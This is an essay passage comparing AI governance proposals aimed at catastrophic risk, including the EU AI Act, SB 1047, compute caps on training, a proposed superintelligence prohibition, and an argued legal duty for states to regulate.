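The EU's AI Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, and bans uses classed as an unacceptable risk. This is cautious, but sorting uses by risk is different from acting when nobody knows the risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, write that the act does not directly address human extinction, although it requires that people can safely switch certain systems off.

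SB 1047 was only partly precautionary. Druzin and colleagues quote a description of its aim as reducing the danger from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which is clearly precautionary. But the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, an ordinary legal standard that courts apply to drivers and doctors. In a dispute, a regulator acting under a truly precautionary law can rely on a credible but unproved threat, while a court applying SB 1047 would have asked whether the developer had been careless.

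Amodei's proposed legislation would give regulators more power than any of these American laws. Besides the waiting period, it would require risk assessments when a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and testing by government bodies or testers they license. Authorities could block training or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk or lacked safeguards to match its abilities. Regulators would have to define unacceptable risk in advance. Otherwise, companies would be unable to plan and officials could ban whatever they disliked. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for damage caused by their carelessness.

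### Computing caps, a prohibition and a duty to regulate

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would prevent superintelligence from being built for now. The AI he wants to prevent combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He proposes that governments track the computing power used in AI and set hard caps on how much anyone may use to train or run a system. Developers of the most dangerous combination would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful, and they would have to guarantee safety and control before development. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability.

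Aguirre thinks people could keep most of the benefits by building "Tool AI", systems that are powerful but lack at least one of the three properties. If he is right, a ban would sacrifice much less than its critics fear. This is more plausible for medical research, where scientists already use specialised systems, than for every problem a superintelligence might solve. He expects the caps to be enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could track the chips and build limits into them.

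A fixed cap on computing power would become less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the central estimate used by Cunningham and colleagues, then after three years developers could train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing power at the start. If it improves tenfold a year, they could train one that would have needed 1,000 times as much. Governments would have to either keep lowering the cap, which would eventually restrict ordinary uses of computers, or find a way to control algorithms, which are much easier to copy than chips. A cap is therefore better suited to delaying superintelligence than to preventing it permanently.

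In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. Signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI. This is the strictest form of "proceed if safety is shown", because scientists and the public, rather than the developer, judge whether the condition is met. It answers the objection that a company should not gamble with everyone's lives. But unless supporters say how much agreement counts as consensus, a few determined sceptics could keep the ban in force whatever the evidence showed, and governments under pressure could declare a consensus too early.

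Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. They hold that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that human rights law also requires states to protect life, including against threats from private companies.

The claim about general international law is the weakest step, since they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the principle. They also start from general agreement that the risk is above zero, which is true of almost any imaginable catastrophe, so they need evidence that the threat is credible. The duty would still be useful, because citizens and other states could demand that a government explain why it had done nothing. But it would not by itself oblige a government to ban superintelligence. A state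 that required safety cases and independent inspections could claim to have met the duty, and its critics would have to show that those measures left too much danger.
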